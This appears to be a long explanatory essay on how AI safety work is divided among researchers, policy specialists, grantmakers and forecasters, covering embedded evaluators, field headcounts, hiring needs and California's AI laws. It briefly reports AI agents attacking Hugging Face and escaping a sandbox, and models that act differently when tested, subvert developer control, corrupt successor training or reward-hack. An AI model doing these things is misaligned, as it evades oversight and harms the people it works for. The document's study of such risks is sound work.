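# How work in AI safety is divided among researchers, policy specialists, grantmakers and forecasters

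## The four kinds of work and how many people do each

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. These harms range from criminals using a model to plan attacks to AI systems acting against the people who built them. In 2015, perhaps thirty to fifty people worked on this full time. More than a thousand do now, in AI companies, universities, governments and charities, and most of them work in research, policy, grantmaking or forecasting.

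A technical researcher studies or builds methods to make AI systems safe, or to test whether they are. A policy specialist researches, drafts, advocates or carries out rules for AI, and may work in a government, a company or a think tank. A grantmaker investigates projects, recommends which ones a funder should pay for, and sometimes starts a project by finding people to run it. A forecaster estimates what will happen with AI, and when, in a form that somebody can check afterwards, such as "a 20% chance by the end of 2028" rather than "sooner than people think". Some people fit none of these descriptions, notably the generalists who found and manage organisations, who may be in short supply.

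Deciding what the field as a whole should do next isn't clearly part of any of these jobs. It takes strategic judgement, meaning skill at deciding which problems and actions matter most for the outcome, usually with little feedback. This makes the skill hard to verify. A researcher often learns within weeks whether an experiment worked, but may never learn whether it was the right one to run, because nobody can observe which work, if any, prevented a catastrophe. People in all four jobs have some claim to this skill.

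### Should outside evaluators work inside AI companies?

An evaluator tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Until recently, companies often gave outside evaluators a nearly finished model shortly before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

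Technical researchers work out what such an evaluator would look at. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gives three reasons why testing the final version isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as how it monitors the model and whether that monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested.

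The next day, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. By November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had laid out a plan, with names and dates, for a team of six to spend four months inside OpenAI. They will check whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' control, whether hard tests can provoke subversion, whether any model has tried it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Few people outside technical research could have drawn up that list, but it doesn't settle whether six capable researchers should spend four months on these checks or on something else, such as repairing the flaws they expect to find.

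A company can withdraw a pilot that it offered voluntarily, so policy specialists work on how government could support such arrangements. In *Send Them In*, the policy writer Leicht proposes that the US government back outside evaluators to investigate incidents and to monitor the companies continuously from within. Leicht's reasons for using evaluators instead of officials are mostly institutional. The government lacks the staff, and several departments are fighting over AI policy, so expertise that one builds up could go to waste if another wins. Evaluators also already know the companies' people, and a third party with little power of its own would be less intrusive than officials in the companies' offices. Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will act in time, and so proposes starting with phone calls from the White House, while calling that way of governing objectionable.

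State legislatures offer another route, but using it takes knowledge of legislative details that someone who designs excellent tests for deception has no particular reason to have. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) follows a proposal under which outside evaluators would have to check the most powerful models for catastrophic risks. The state Senate passed it in July 2026 as part of an economic development bill, but the House version has no such provision. Negotiators were still working on the bill in early December, and it will fail if the two chambers can't agree by 5 January.

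Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable ("frontier") models. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially, so their funding has to come from elsewhere. METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

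A grantmaker who likes the idea still has to choose between giving METR more and helping to create a competitor. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, but that it is unreasonable to ask a government to rely on just one organisation. Creating a competitor would mean persuading particular people to leave good jobs, and a funder who has read hundreds of applications may know better than anyone who those people are. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that governments and industry should ensure evaluators have funding. Industry funding is hard to reconcile with financial independence unless it passes through a pool that no single company controls.

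How urgent this is depends on how soon AI could escape human control. If that is ten years away, a government has time to train its own inspectors, and rushing to deputise a few non-profits looks like a mistake. If it is one year away, only organisations that already exist can do the work. Leicht's case relies heavily on the shorter timeline, as do the calls for regulation that followed an assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. NPR reported that the assessment had worried people in the field about how close companies are to recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI builds more powerful AI by itself. Forecasters estimate how close that stage is, but even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle which policy to choose, because a short timeline can be an argument for halting development as well as for monitoring it more closely.

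### Who gave the idea priority

Researchers had been arguing since at least early 2025 that tests of the final model come too late. The idea became a priority in September 2026, when the heads of frontier companies called for embedded evaluators as a first step towards pacing AI development, as Apollo Research recounts. The companies then wrote many of the terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI published for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before findings are published. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR's staff may set their own priorities, but only within one large training run and the agreed access, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz,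 2026).

Safety researchers complained to NPR that the access in OpenAI's pilot fell well short of an employee's. Assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack, and if an employee approaches Apollo's team without prior approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot is good news but also breaks Altman's promise. Both judgments seem fair given the published terms.

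In this case, control over access mattered more than any kind of expertise. A statute could shift that control to legislators. But the field also had its own decisions to make. Apollo Research had to commit six people, funders had to commit money, and Leicht asks people with access to the administration to spend their limited time lobbying for this solution. Each of those is a bet that embedding evaluators is the best use of the same people, money or hours. Brundage (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate accounts do. That is a good reason to want more scrutiny, but it doesn't show that scrutiny should come before everything else the field might do. The ranking depends on what a test can show, what a legislature will pass, who is available to hire and how much time there is, and few people know all of that first-hand.

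### Where the division came from

In 2017 Carrick Flynn, then the main recruiter for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, tried to set out what kinds of people AI policy needed. Flynn divided the work into four kinds. Strategy research is the study of how humanity can best get through the arrival of advanced AI. Disentanglement research, which Flynn thought strategy most lacked, means breaking questions that are too vague to study into ones that people can study. Flynn's model for this was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Implementation is the lobbying, politics, communications and allocation of funds that put a strategy into effect. Operations is the work of building and running the institutions that everybody else works in.

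Under this scheme, strategy would stay unclear until the disentanglers made progress, and most implementation had to wait for strategy, because a bad early law is hard to reverse. Flynn thought only three or four recommendations to governments were safe to make at the time, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

One reader objected that if careful people held back, less careful ones would write the policy and keep the influence they gained by being early. Another doubted that clever outsiders could reason their way to a strategy for governments and companies they had never worked in. Flynn later marked the essay as no longer endorsed, and events have supported the objection to waiting. Massachusetts senators voted for independent evaluators two months before Apollo Research published its principles for embedding them.

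Today's jobs only partly match Flynn's categories. Flynn listed forecasting as one of half a dozen kinds of expertise that strategy research could use, and grantmaking as one task within implementation, but both are now full-time occupations. One reader of the draft asked where comparing possible policies belonged, since it was neither strategy nor lobbying. Policy specialists now do a good deal of this work. Flynn's scheme covered only policy work, so it left out technical research. Disentanglement never became a common job. Flynn thought the ability was so rare, and so hard to spot in advance, that only a record of success could identify people who had it. A few small groups, such as Forethought, do something similar full time. Otherwise, the closest equivalent is strategic judgement, which is not a job title.

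### How many people there are

Nobody has published a count of the field by these four roles. The best available figures divide it into only two groups. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one person working full time) did technical AI safety work and about 500 did non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy.

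| | 2022 estimate (FTEs) | 2025 estimate (FTEs) | Organisations, 2025 | Yearly growth in FTEs, from a model of 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | about 600 | 67 | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | about 500 | 49 | about 30% |

McAleese found organisations with Google Search and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications. The final number for each organisation was an intuitive guess. For non-technical groups, it included a guess at what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

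The non-technical estimate rose from 100 to 500 people in three years, which is about 71% a year, far above the modelled 30% in the last column. If the non-technical side had grown by 30% a year, it would have had about 230 people in 2022, not 100. A good part of the rise probably comes from McAleese having found more organisations the second time. But the model also understates growth, because it inflates past numbers by giving each organisation its present size from the day it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010. The gap is smaller on the technical side, where a doubling in three years is about 26% a year, against a modelled 21%.

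The most common objection was that the count is too low. An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so had missed university researchers who do the same work under another name. McAleese agreed. The count gave the centre 10 FTEs, but the academic estimated that it had about 18. The count also left out several Chinese groups.

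The count of company staff is a bigger concern. The first published version of the technical list gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, together about 15% of the total. But Fortune (2026), in an article on the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, places most expertise in frontier AI safety inside the companies that build the models. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless expertise has very little to do with headcount.

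Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all gone up between the two estimates, and inferred that the current technical figure might be 50 to 100% too low, which would put the true number between 900 and 1,200. Some of the upward revision came from the change in the growth model, which weakens that inference. The estimate also overcounts in places. It lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, with 25 people, but a member of the centre's staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

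No one seems to have made a new count for 2026. One rough extrapolation from McAleese's figures gives about 1,400 people, of whom perhaps 50 are grantmakers. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, expected the true total to be higher.

There isn't even a rough estimate of the number of forecasters. The first version of McAleese's lists describes only one organisation as doing forecasting, the research group Epoch AI, with 5 people on the technical list and 20 on the other. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of when AI will reach various abilities, is listed under advocacy. The lists don't include people who forecast in their spare time.

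### Jobs that overlap

Counting is hard partly because many people do more than one of the jobs. METR appears on the technical list, under evaluations, with 31 staff. Its best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Producing this measurement is research, but forecasters extend the trend to guess when models will handle week-long or month-long projects, and policy specialists cite the measurement to legislators. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) aims to find better predictors of the abilities that could lead to loss of control, which is close to forecasting. It also describes all three of METR's main lines of work as contributing to companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk.

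METR's output since then has been just as mixed. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a test of an OpenAI model before its release, a review of an Anthropic risk assessment, notes on how modelling assumptions change the time-horizon results, and software for running evaluations that at least one government unit uses. METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI, which would ordinarily count as policy work. Apollo Research also combines research and policy work. Its staff design experiments, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate.

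People also move between employers. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, Curi reports, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation (after the investigation had ended, according to METR). AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to judging what models can do. Leicht thinks engineers who would go quiet around a government inspector will talk to an evaluator they know, but that the evaluator is also less likely to be hard on them.

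## Technical researchers: their skills and their claim to set strategy

Technical researchers are probably the largest of the four groups, and their jobs vary considerably. The fullest evidence on these differences comes from MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with senior mentors. MATS has a stake in the answer because it wants employers to hire the people it trains, but few organisations know those employers better. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast episode with a MATS director, reports that the programme has 446 alumni, working at nearly every AI safety organisation.

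### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews for MATS with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. They sorted research talent into three rough profiles.

Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, link theory to experiment and often start new research agendas. Most can design and run experiments, but they use their own theory of the problem to decide which ones are worth running. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next, usually within an agenda someone else started. Ethan Perez is the main example. Others are Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, who work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators. Most people don't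 fit one profile neatly, especially experienced researchers.

| Who was asked | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

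The companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted people who could clear it. Small organisations mostly exist to pursue one founder's ideas, so they had little use for a second person with a different vision. They began to need managers at around 20 staff. Funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but would rather see proposals within a few promising directions than many speculative new ones. Academics also wanted Iterators most, though they rated Connectors higher than the companies did. In the discussion that followed, a co-author of the report said that many interviewees had asked for something like fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

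One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. That seems right, because the interviews measured vacancies, and someone who starts a new agenda creates vacancies instead of filling one. The team replied that it had deliberately said little about what founding new organisations would require. Low demand for Connectors in 2024 is therefore poor evidence that the field had enough of them.

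Of the three profiles, the Connector's work comes closest to strategy, because it involves deciding which problems matter before anyone can test the answer. Connectors are also the hardest to assess. Many hold detailed views of how advanced AI could go wrong that no experiment can yet correct, and most interviewees thought that spotting a good Connector takes extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. The field has its best evidence about Iterators, whose daily work least resembles strategy. An employer can compare them by how many good papers they have written or how fast they finish a programming test.

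Employers don't always want strategic opinions. Several growing organisations told yams and colleagues that people with vision and research taste (the ability to pick questions that turn out to be worth answering) seemed unwilling to compromise. These organisations were looking for managers, so they preferred people with good soft skills and some knowledge of AI safety to people with strong views on strategy who might not cooperate.

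### What employers wanted by late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS carried out 23 more interviews, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman alone conducted and analysed them and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations from its own understanding of the field, and the results are a synthesis of impressions. The report gives no counts for its claims about what a majority of technical organisations expect. Most interviews concerned technical work. In the smaller number on governance, interviewees mainly cited a lack of government experience.

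The main finding was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision suffers, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who need little of it. These organisations also can't tolerate many hiring mistakes, so they rely on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. This is a sensible way to hire, but it lets established researchers largely decide who joins them, which may narrow the range of views in the field.

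The shortage wasn't universal. Some larger organisations had the capacity to supervise more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

AI companies also separate safety research from production work. A researcher might find a way to make a model produce fewer harmful outputs. A production engineer then has to build it into the real system without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody outside the companies can study this work, according to MATS, and the companies mostly fill these jobs with their existing engineers. Outside researchers therefore lack knowledge that is important for strategy, since a safety method helps only if a company can tolerate its side effects.

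Interviewees thought automation was making the shortage of experienced people worse. Senior engineers notice and correct poor design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept the code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it all. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical tasks and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

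MATS said it hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up. It had the impression that the three profiles still made sense but that demand was shifting. Companies still wanted Iterators, but they expected AI to take over much of the iterating and were looking for people with exceptional taste. In 2024, interviewees disagreed even about the direction in which needs would change, so the timing of these expectations isn't very reliable.

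### How much of the research AI now does

The idea that AI would take over execution before the choice of questions is older than the MATS interviews. The AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D* considered engineering easier to automate than generating ideas. So far they have been right about engineering. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. In one standard test, Anthropic asks a model to speed up a small training program without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. In April, Claude made it about 52 times faster on average.

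*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a broader measure that the company published in September, which credited Claude with leading 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and graded them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The share that Claude led had been below 1% in February. People and AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and Claude did none of it with full autonomy. Claude also did the grading, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

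OpenAI's research agents still need human help. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. But somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

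AI systems also do safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave Claude-powered agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

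In August the company extended this to ten faults in AI models, from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the score that a model is trained to maximise). Anthropic reported that Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap on each fault and scored higher than 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to devise methods. The humans couldn't test and revise their proposals, while Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in one run on a small model. The comparison is weak evidence about who has better ideas, but an employer who can run 150 attempts cheaply has less need for a junior researcher to run them.

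This fits what employers told MATS about execution by junior staff. But the company figures don't compare senior with junior staff, so the claim that automation favours experienced people is still based on interviews.

It is harder to tell whether research taste will keep its value. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and its staff still set priorities. That share would be small even if agents did a lot of the planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. Anthropic tested judgement more directly. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's. It preferred those of the best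 model of November 2025 51% of the time and those of the best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, so the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. The rise over five months is more informative, and Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Still, choosing the next step in an afternoon's debugging is very different from choosing a research agenda.

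Outside the AI companies, scientists already use AI to look for questions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked the model what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. This weakens the assumption that people will keep choosing the questions while AI does the rest, though it doesn't show that the model's suggestions were good.

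### Why strategy might have to rest on technical knowledge

Almost every plan for making AI safe depends on some method working. If the planner misjudges what the method can do, good politics and management won't make up for the mistake.

Agents scored 97% where humans scored 23%, but a technical researcher assessing a plan to hand most safety research over to AI agents would also ask whether the winning methods worked elsewhere and how the agents got their score. The methods didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Both experiments used problems on which an objective measure could show whether a method had worked. Much of safety research has no such measure, and there the people who check an agent's work can miss its mistakes. The plan might therefore fail on the problems where failure is most dangerous. Someone who saw only the scores might instead conclude that the field should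 stop training researchers and buy computing power.

The same goes for putting evaluators inside AI companies. Their usefulness depends on whether their tests can expose a model that behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. A policy specialist who overrates the tests could write a law that gives false reassurance.

Technical knowledge also helps people choose whom to believe. A strategist without it can ask experts, but experts disagree, and someone who knows machine learning can often tell when someone else is bluffing. Researchers made this point in reply to Nanda's argument, discussed below, and it is probably the best reason to doubt that advisers can fully replace first-hand knowledge.

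In one online exchange about AI strategy, a participant claimed that a person's views on the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) determine about 90% of the variation in strategy. Another answered that people who agree on how hard alignment is still disagree hugely about strategy. They differ over what rival groups might agree to, how conflicts would unfold, and how an organisation that professes to care about safety behaves internally.

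The reply seems closer to the truth. Two researchers may both think that current methods would fail on a much more capable system. One may want an international halt, while the other expects a halt to collapse and wants the most careful company to stay ahead. More experiments on models won't settle their disagreement. Technical knowledge can rule out a plan that relies on an ineffective method, but several very different plans often remain.

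### Nanda's argument about research records

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Audiences at talks often ask him whether interpretability will help, or whether any of it matters if some companies ignore safety. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (2025), Nanda argued that people take his answers much too seriously.

The argument starts from the premise that experiments give more feedback than strategy, which relies on extrapolating from past trends and drawing analogies. Some people do excellent work with constant correction and poor work without it. Such a person could build an impressive research record and hold bad strategic views for years, because nothing corrects those views.

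Nanda then says that a strategist needs either enough technical knowledge to notice a serious confusion or ready access to experts. It also helps to have some sense of what a technique may eventually achieve and what its limits will be. Writing efficient code and knowing every recent paper matter much less for strategy, although both are important for research.

Strategy also requires knowledge that researchers aren't selected for. The questions Nanda lists are what future AI systems will be like, whether governments will launch something like a Manhattan Project for AI, which companies are likely to get there first, and how much cost or lost performance developers will accept for safety. A strategist also has to weigh the danger of losing control of AI against deliberate misuse, accidents and other risks. Someone can spend ten years becoming an excellent interpretability researcher without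 learning much about most of these subjects.

A good research record is only weak evidence of strategic skill. Nanda calls the evidence "weak" in the essay's summary but "moderate", though far from sufficient, in the body, so it is unclear exactly how much weight to give it. Groundbreaking research is stronger evidence, especially if someone has done it more than once, since one success may be luck. But even repeated success shows only that the person can pursue an ambitious research goal, not that they can tell which goals will matter when very advanced AI arrives.

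Nanda concedes that researchers have some advantages, since they spend their days with others who think about AI safety and they can report what the field believes. But people's opinions often reflect those of the people they talk to most, so long experience may make someone better at describing the consensus without making the consensus more accurate.

Nanda accepts that strategists need a minimum of technical knowledge, so the disagreement is over how high that minimum is and whether access to experts can replace it. Nanda's argument doesn't show that anyone else is better placed to set strategy. Policy specialists, grantmakers and forecasters also get little feedback on strategy, and no job selects for everything on Nanda's list. One reader observed that if everyone deserves less trust than people had assumed, the ranking of whom to listen to may not change, but everyone should be much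 less certain.

Another reply was that prominent researchers do have better views than their research skill alone would explain, because they get confidential information and the time of well-informed people. But more people also try to win them over. Another reader doubted that audiences confuse the two skills, and thought they mostly want the opinions of somebody close to the people in charge. If so, telling audiences that research and strategy are different skills won't do much to change whom they listen to.

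### Can anyone test for strategic skill?

A reader who works on AI policy strategy agreed with Nanda but thought the type of research matters. In the reader's view, interpretability may be unusually poor training for strategy because it gives such fast feedback, while some social science is good training. The reader also said that good strategists divide the future into distinct scenarios, read widely outside their field and understand power. Someone who understands power, the reader suggested, could read a leaked group chat between senior officials and quickly work out who had influence over whom.

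Nanda asked how anyone could tell who had good judgement in a subject with so little feedback. The reader offered two signs. Some of the people the reader had in mind had political influence, for instance over the Biden administration's executive order on AI or over chip export controls. Others were connected to a major idea in governance or technical safety, often because they had noticed that something was missing years before it became relevant.

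A person who helped to shape an executive order must have judged fairly well what officials would accept, and many researchers couldn't do that. But someone who pushed through a harmful rule would have shown the same skill. Nanda objected that political influence seemed to be a different skill from strategy, since many influential politicians have been incompetent in other ways. The reader replied that advisers' jobs may depend more on strategic skill than politicians' jobs do. That makes an adviser's influence a little better as evidence of strategic skill, although advisers can also get their positions through loyalty or good connections.

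Early recognition of an important idea is the better test, because the person has to commit to a view before it is popular. Nanda called it a special case of a good forecasting record. But nobody scores this record, and people tend to remember a person's idea that caught on and forget the ones that didn't. With more than a thousand people in the field, a few will look far-sighted by luck. An idea may also become important because powerful people adopted it. Researchers who said early on that it is too late to evaluate models only once they are finished would pass, but nobody knows yet whether acting on that idea will prevent harm. The test would be fairer if strategists published dated lists of the problems they expected to matter, so that others could count the misses.

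Somebody else suggested asking people whether they try hard to have good strategic views, since many researchers will readily admit that they don't. This takes little effort and is probably useful for screening people out, but it can't distinguish good strategists from people who are merely confident in their views.

Nanda admitted to having no great answer. Nanda does trust people more if they took a position on a subject Nanda knows well, such as interpretability, that seemed wrong or even ridiculous at the time but that Nanda later accepted. Chris Olah and Buck Shlegeris both earned credit this way. This test guards against admiring people merely for agreeing with you. But only someone who knows the subject can apply it, and when the subject is interpretability, it mostly identifies good judgement about research, which Nanda had just argued is weak evidence of good judgement about strategy.

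## Policy specialists: their skills and their claim to set strategy

Policy specialists get a kind of feedback that researchers lack. Within a year or two they learn whether a bill passed, who opposed it and what its author gave up to save it, though they seldom learn whether the law made anyone safer.

### Five kinds of policy work

Policy researchers work out what a rule should require and whether it would do what its supporters expect. The work suits people who can read both statutes and technical reports closely, and who enjoy finding cases that a definition fails to cover.

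Drafters turn recommendations into legal text. Most are legislators' aides or committee staff, and outside groups often help them. They have to settle questions a research report can leave open, such as how many deaths count as a catastrophe, and guess how a company's lawyers will read each phrase two years later.

Advocates try to get bills passed. They need to know which legislators might change their minds, which groups will turn up to a hearing and when to accept a weaker bill. A good researcher's habits can hinder this work, because advocates often have to defend a bill whose flaws they know better than its opponents do.

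Officials carry out the law by building the reporting system, hiring people to run it and deciding whether a particular event counts. Many of these jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and most require living near the government in question.

Policy staff at AI companies write the safety rules their company promises to follow, and they lobby governments. Unlike most outsiders, they know what the company's engineers would tolerate, but they also work for one of the parties that any new law would bind.

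People move between these jobs quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advised California on how to carry out SB 53, its main AI safety law. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published the advice in November, one of the thirteen writers worked at the state office that receives companies' incident reports, two at Coefficient Giving and one at Anthropic.

### What reading can't teach

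MATS's late-2025 interviews are among the few recent sources on what policy employers look for, though only a minority covered governance, and MATS doesn't say how many. Interviewees said that many technically strong candidates lacked government experience and didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy.

A good textbook would fix some of that. The rest is tacit knowledge that people pick up on the job, such as how institutions behave, when to act, how to build relationships across party lines and how to get something through a bureaucracy. A legislature's published procedures don't show which committee chair would trade one clause for another, or whose warnings a senator takes seriously. Officials share this with people they trust, and much of it goes out of date when those officials leave.

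Timing is hard to teach for similar reasons. In July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that the California state senator Scott Wiener had turned a modest AI bill into a broad transparency measure. An expert report had recommended transparency three weeks earlier, and the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws. These events made it a good month to expand the bill, which a policy specialist could not have learned from a guide on how to amend one.

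Interviewees also wanted people who could explain technical matters in memos and meetings, work with opponents and settle for partial wins. They thought these social skills often separated successful candidates from equally analytical people who struggled. MATS's remedy is to place trainees in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which it considers far more valuable than independent policy projects. That sounds right, though employers who built their careers in government may overrate the experience, and there were too few interviews to rule this out.

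### Technical AI governance

Some jobs need both technical and policy knowledge. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of this hybrid field, defines it as technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI. Its 33 authors came from 25 institutions and ranged from the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio to Robert Trager, who studies international politics.

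The field exists because a rule that is simple to state often depends on an unsolved technical problem. A law that covers only the largest models needs some way to measure size. A law that requires audits needs tests that give different auditors the same result, and a way to give auditors access without exposing the company's secrets. A treaty to pause AI development would need a way to detect violations.

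By 2026 legislators were creating demand for such work. California's SB 813 sets up a scheme of independent verification organisations, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether an AI system does better than the legal minimum. Another new law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, but someone still has to work out what the auditors should measure.

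Incident reports raise technical questions too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed what a useful report would contain, including how hard it had been to escape the sandbox (the sealed-off computer environment meant to contain the agents), whether the instructions had put the agents under strong pressure, and how long the company took to notice. Some of these questions came from Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the 2024 paper. A lawyer who asked only for "a description of the incident" might get none of these details.

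The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes a proposal from November 2026 that California should be able to cap recursive self-improvement. This may be the hardest problem. To enforce a cap, officials would need to measure how far an AI system was designing its successor. Companies publish figures on how much of their research AI leads, but they choose their own definitions.

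A policy specialist who works in AI safety can contribute to strategy by noticing that a popular bill depends on a test nobody has invented, which many lobbyists would miss.

### How California wrote SB 53

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to assess catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said he wanted rules informed by an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and appointed a group of experts to provide one.

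The group's leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would choose their own safety practices but disclose them, and outsiders would check. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

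SB 53 already protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Wiener's July amendments added much of what the experts had proposed, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traces several provisions to their proposals. The experts wanted companies to report incidents and users to have the option, so the bill let members of the public file reports too. They observed that ordinary whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal acts, which would leave out an employee who reveals that a company broke its own safety policy. The bill therefore protected disclosures about catastrophic risk. They also wanted definitions that could change with the technology, and the bill let the state's Attorney General update which companies it covered.

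The drafters had to turn these principles into numbers. They gave companies 15 days to report an incident and defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They applied the bill to developers that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a threshold SB 1047 also used.

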